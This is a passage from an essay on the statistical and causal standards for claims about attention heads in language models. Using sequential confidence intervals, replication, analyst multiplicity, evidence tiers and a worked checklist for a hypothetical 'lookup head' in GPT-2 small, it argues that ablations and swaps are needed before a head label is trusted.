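The values $\delta_n$ sum to $\delta$ over all $n$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the chance that any of the intervals misses the true average is at most 5%. After 2,000 tests, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 if we had fixed the number of tests in advance and checked the results only once.

The same framework applies to searches over many heads. If we scan the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and report the best, we can divide $\delta$ by 144. This widens the half-width only from 0.070 to 0.078, so there is little reason to skip the correction.

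A second version adapts to how much the scores vary and needs far fewer tests. On the Mary-and-John task, it needed 110 prompts to certify that restoring three name movers recovers at least 90% of the original behaviour on average. The simple version could not certify this within 2,000 prompts.

Asiaee limits each recovery score to the range from 0 to 1, which can overstate a weak head's effect. If restoring a head moves the answer 10% of the way toward the original on half the prompts and 10% away from it on the rest, its true average score is zero, but replacing the negative scores with zeros raises the average to 0.05. A narrow interval also doesn't make the interpretation correct. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates an effect but doesn't establish whether the effect identifies the proposed mechanism.

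In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a three-stage procedure called predict-intervene-validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on new models. They then intervene at several strengths, with controls, and finally test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud applied this to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed the thresholds registered in advance, so the procedure can reject hypotheses.

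The first stage is harder to apply to head 7 because the claim is about one head in one model, so there are no new models to make predictions about. We could instead register a prediction about new prompts, such as "inserting the 'blue' output will raise the gap by at least 1 logit in recipes and emails".

Registration works best together with replication. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, registered its main interventions and then repeated many of them on a second collection of text. One finding, about line breaks, did not replicate there, and the paper now limits it to the original collection. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) adds that a pilot experiment can predict how much testing a claim about mechanism will need, so researchers could register that amount along with the claim.

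### Would a second analyst choose the same label?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much a conclusion depends on choices that competent researchers make differently. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and circuit analysis could be one source for that documentation. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

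Just under half of the combinations (7,561) produced a statement, and 73% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement (41% of the total) credited early layers, and the second most common (28%) credited late layers. Using the same evaluation measure throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59%. Even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only whether they credited early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs disagreed.

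The study covers one model and one task, and it treats every published setting as equally defensible, although some may be worse than others. It also used fast approximations to ablation to search for circuits. It doesn't directly address individual heads, but its rule is easy to apply to them. Mahale would accept a statement for official documents only if it holds in at least 80% to 95% of the combinations, depending on the tolerance. For head 7, we could combine three stand-in values, two measures and three templates, and report how many of the 18 versions support the label.

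*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes organising this kind of checking across the field. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Under the proposal, researchers could post replications, failures and corrections on a shared platform at any time, and a system would track which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that a head in GPT-2 small did not do what its label implies, the system would warn people who had used that head to interpret their own results.

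Some checking could be automated. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code as well as reading the write-ups. Someone who read only the write-up could easily miss an error like the one Huang found, where the code zeroed a slice of the whole layer's output instead of one head.

### Objections to these standards

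Barez and colleagues concede that their full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies. But testing one head takes much less compute than searching a whole model. Comparing that head with 50 control heads, using three stand-in values and 200 prompts, takes $3 \times 51 \times 200$, or 30,600, runs on short prompts. Tests on long contexts, combinations of heads and ordinary text take the most compute. Researchers who don't have enough can leave those tests out and make a narrower claim.

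Requiring causal proof during exploration could make researchers abandon a good idea before anyone has developed it. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field should begin informally, and they want guidelines to set only minimum requirements. Lin and Liu's protocol applies only to causal language, so a researcher who reports that "head 7 attends to the requested colour" doesn't need to provide an identification strategy.

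A related objection is that practical success is enough, whatever the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. This reply is persuasive when someone extends a result to new conditions, but much less so when someone tests a tool in the conditions where people will use it.

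Authors may learn to paste in standard assumptions. Lin and Liu recognise this risk and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. But an author can meet their fourth requirement by saying what finding would count against each assumption, without looking for that finding. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A requirement to run at least one experiment that could have made the authors withdraw the label would be harder to satisfy by rote.

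Causal tests also rest on assumptions. When we ablate a head, we assume that the stand-in value is harmless, and when we do a swap, we assume that it uses normal pathways. This is the main reason to disclose assumptions, but an ablation is still stronger evidence than an attention picture. If we want to know whether the model's answer depends on head 7, the picture requires us to assume the dependence itself, while the ablation requires assumptions about the method, which we can vary. It is also better to run two tests that could go wrong in different ways than to repeat one test.

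### Matching the evidence to the use

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers. A *proposed* claim is precise and measured but has no causal support. A *causally suggestive* claim has an ablation that beats a random control. A *mechanistically supported* claim also needs sufficiency, specificity and replication. The last two tiers, *triangulated* and *validated*, need independent methods and a complete account within a stated scope. The weakest kind of evidence determines the tier, so a label backed by ten good attention studies but no causal test is still only *proposed*. Which tier a claim needs to reach depends on what happens if it is wrong.

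An attention pattern is enough evidence for picking heads to inspect, because a wrong label wastes only some of the researcher's time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades attention as failing on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. That seems too harsh for a claim about attention itself, such as "Head 7 attends mostly to the requested colour in at least 90% of new lists", which is easy to refute if it is false. The greater danger is overlooking heads whose patterns look ordinary, so a shortlist should include some heads chosen by ablation or by their outputs.

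When a system compresses a model's memory by using retrieval-head labels to decide what to delete, a false label only wastes memory, but a missed retrieval head means losing information the model needs. Developers should worry most about the unlabelled heads, like those in Mistral-7B that ruined recall when altered in Bayram's experiment. They can test the deletion directly by compressing the memory and measuring how accurate the answers are, on questions that require understanding as well as copying. If the answers stay accurate on the kind of text the system will handle, developers can use the labels even if some are false, as long as the deletions are better than those made by a rule that needs less computation.

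A published mechanism needs evidence for every part of the claim as worded, because other researchers will build on the label. "Head 7 performs lookup" requires evidence about what the head reads, what it writes, whether the model depends on it, what job it does and how widely the claim holds. Researchers who lack some of this evidence can still publish if they state which part they tested. Mechanistic Validity rates Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task as only causally suggestive on its original evidence, even though that evidence included extensive path patching.

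To support a safety claim, a developer might argue that a model can't use a password in its context because its lookup heads are switched off. The argument fails if the model can use the password by any other route, including one that becomes active only after the heads are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, so a similar argument about those heads would have been badly wrong. The developer would have to remove the heads together with their likely backups, try hard to make the model reveal the password anyway, and have a second team repeat the work with its own settings. The safety claim should then rest on the failure of those attempts, with the head label as an explanation of why they failed.

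An untested label is acceptable in notes, as a search term, and as a reason to run an experiment. The wording should separate what was observed from what the head is thought to do.

| Evidence so far | Acceptable wording |
|---|---|
| Attention only | "Head 7 attends to the requested colour on these prompts (candidate lookup head, not causally tested)" |
| Ablation with matched controls | "The model's answers on these prompts depend on head 7" |
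| Ablation, and swaps with controls | "Head 7 carries the requested colour in these lists, and the answers depend on it" |
| All of these, plus tests for other heads and ordinary text | "Head 7 is a lookup head", with the tested range stated |

"The lookup head" needs the further evidence that no other head does the same job.

### A checklist, applied to head 7

Suppose a researcher working with GPT-2 small reports that head 7 of some layer is the lookup head. Of the model's 144 heads, it had the highest average attention on the requested colour, 0.81 across 200 bicycle prompts. Zeroing it reduced accuracy on those prompts from 98% to 71%. Zeroing 20 random heads, one at a time, left accuracy at 97% on average. The requested colour came last in every prompt.

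| Question | What the researcher did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wording match the evidence? | Claimed a unique function on the basis of attention and one ablation | Fail |
| Does the attention follow the question? | Found high attention on the answer, but the answer was always the last colour | Partial |
| Did the code remove only this head? | Zeroed it before the output matrix and checked the other heads | Pass |
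| Does the effect survive another stand-in value? | Used only zeros | Missing |
| Could the measure detect a smaller effect? | Reported accuracy but no log-probabilities | Partial |
| Did the test use fresh prompts? | Reused the 200 prompts, though choosing by attention limits the bias | Partial |
| Do the control heads match? | Drew them from all layers | Partial |
| Does the report give the uncertainty and the number of heads searched? | Gave the number of heads but no interval | Partial |
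| Does removing the head spare unrelated tasks? | Tested none | Missing |
| Does moving the head's output move the colour, while control outputs don't? | Ran no swaps | Missing |
| Do other heads do the same job? | Removed no heads together | Missing |
| Does the label hold on ordinary text? | Used one template | Missing |
| Does the report state its assumptions and stress at least one? | Stated none | Missing |

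The ablation result is still useful. The 27-point loss is far too large to be chance variation among 200 prompts, and ablating random heads barely reduced accuracy. The researcher could fairly make this causally suggestive claim: "On one template, accuracy depends on head 7, which attends mostly to the requested colour. We have not tested what it writes or whether it selects the colour by owner."

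The next experiment should be the easiest one that could show the label is wrong. Asking about Ana's bike instead of Ben's takes 200 more runs and no new code. The swaps, which take more work, are worth running only if head 7's attention moves to Ana's colour. If it stays on the last colour, the head isn't looking anything up.
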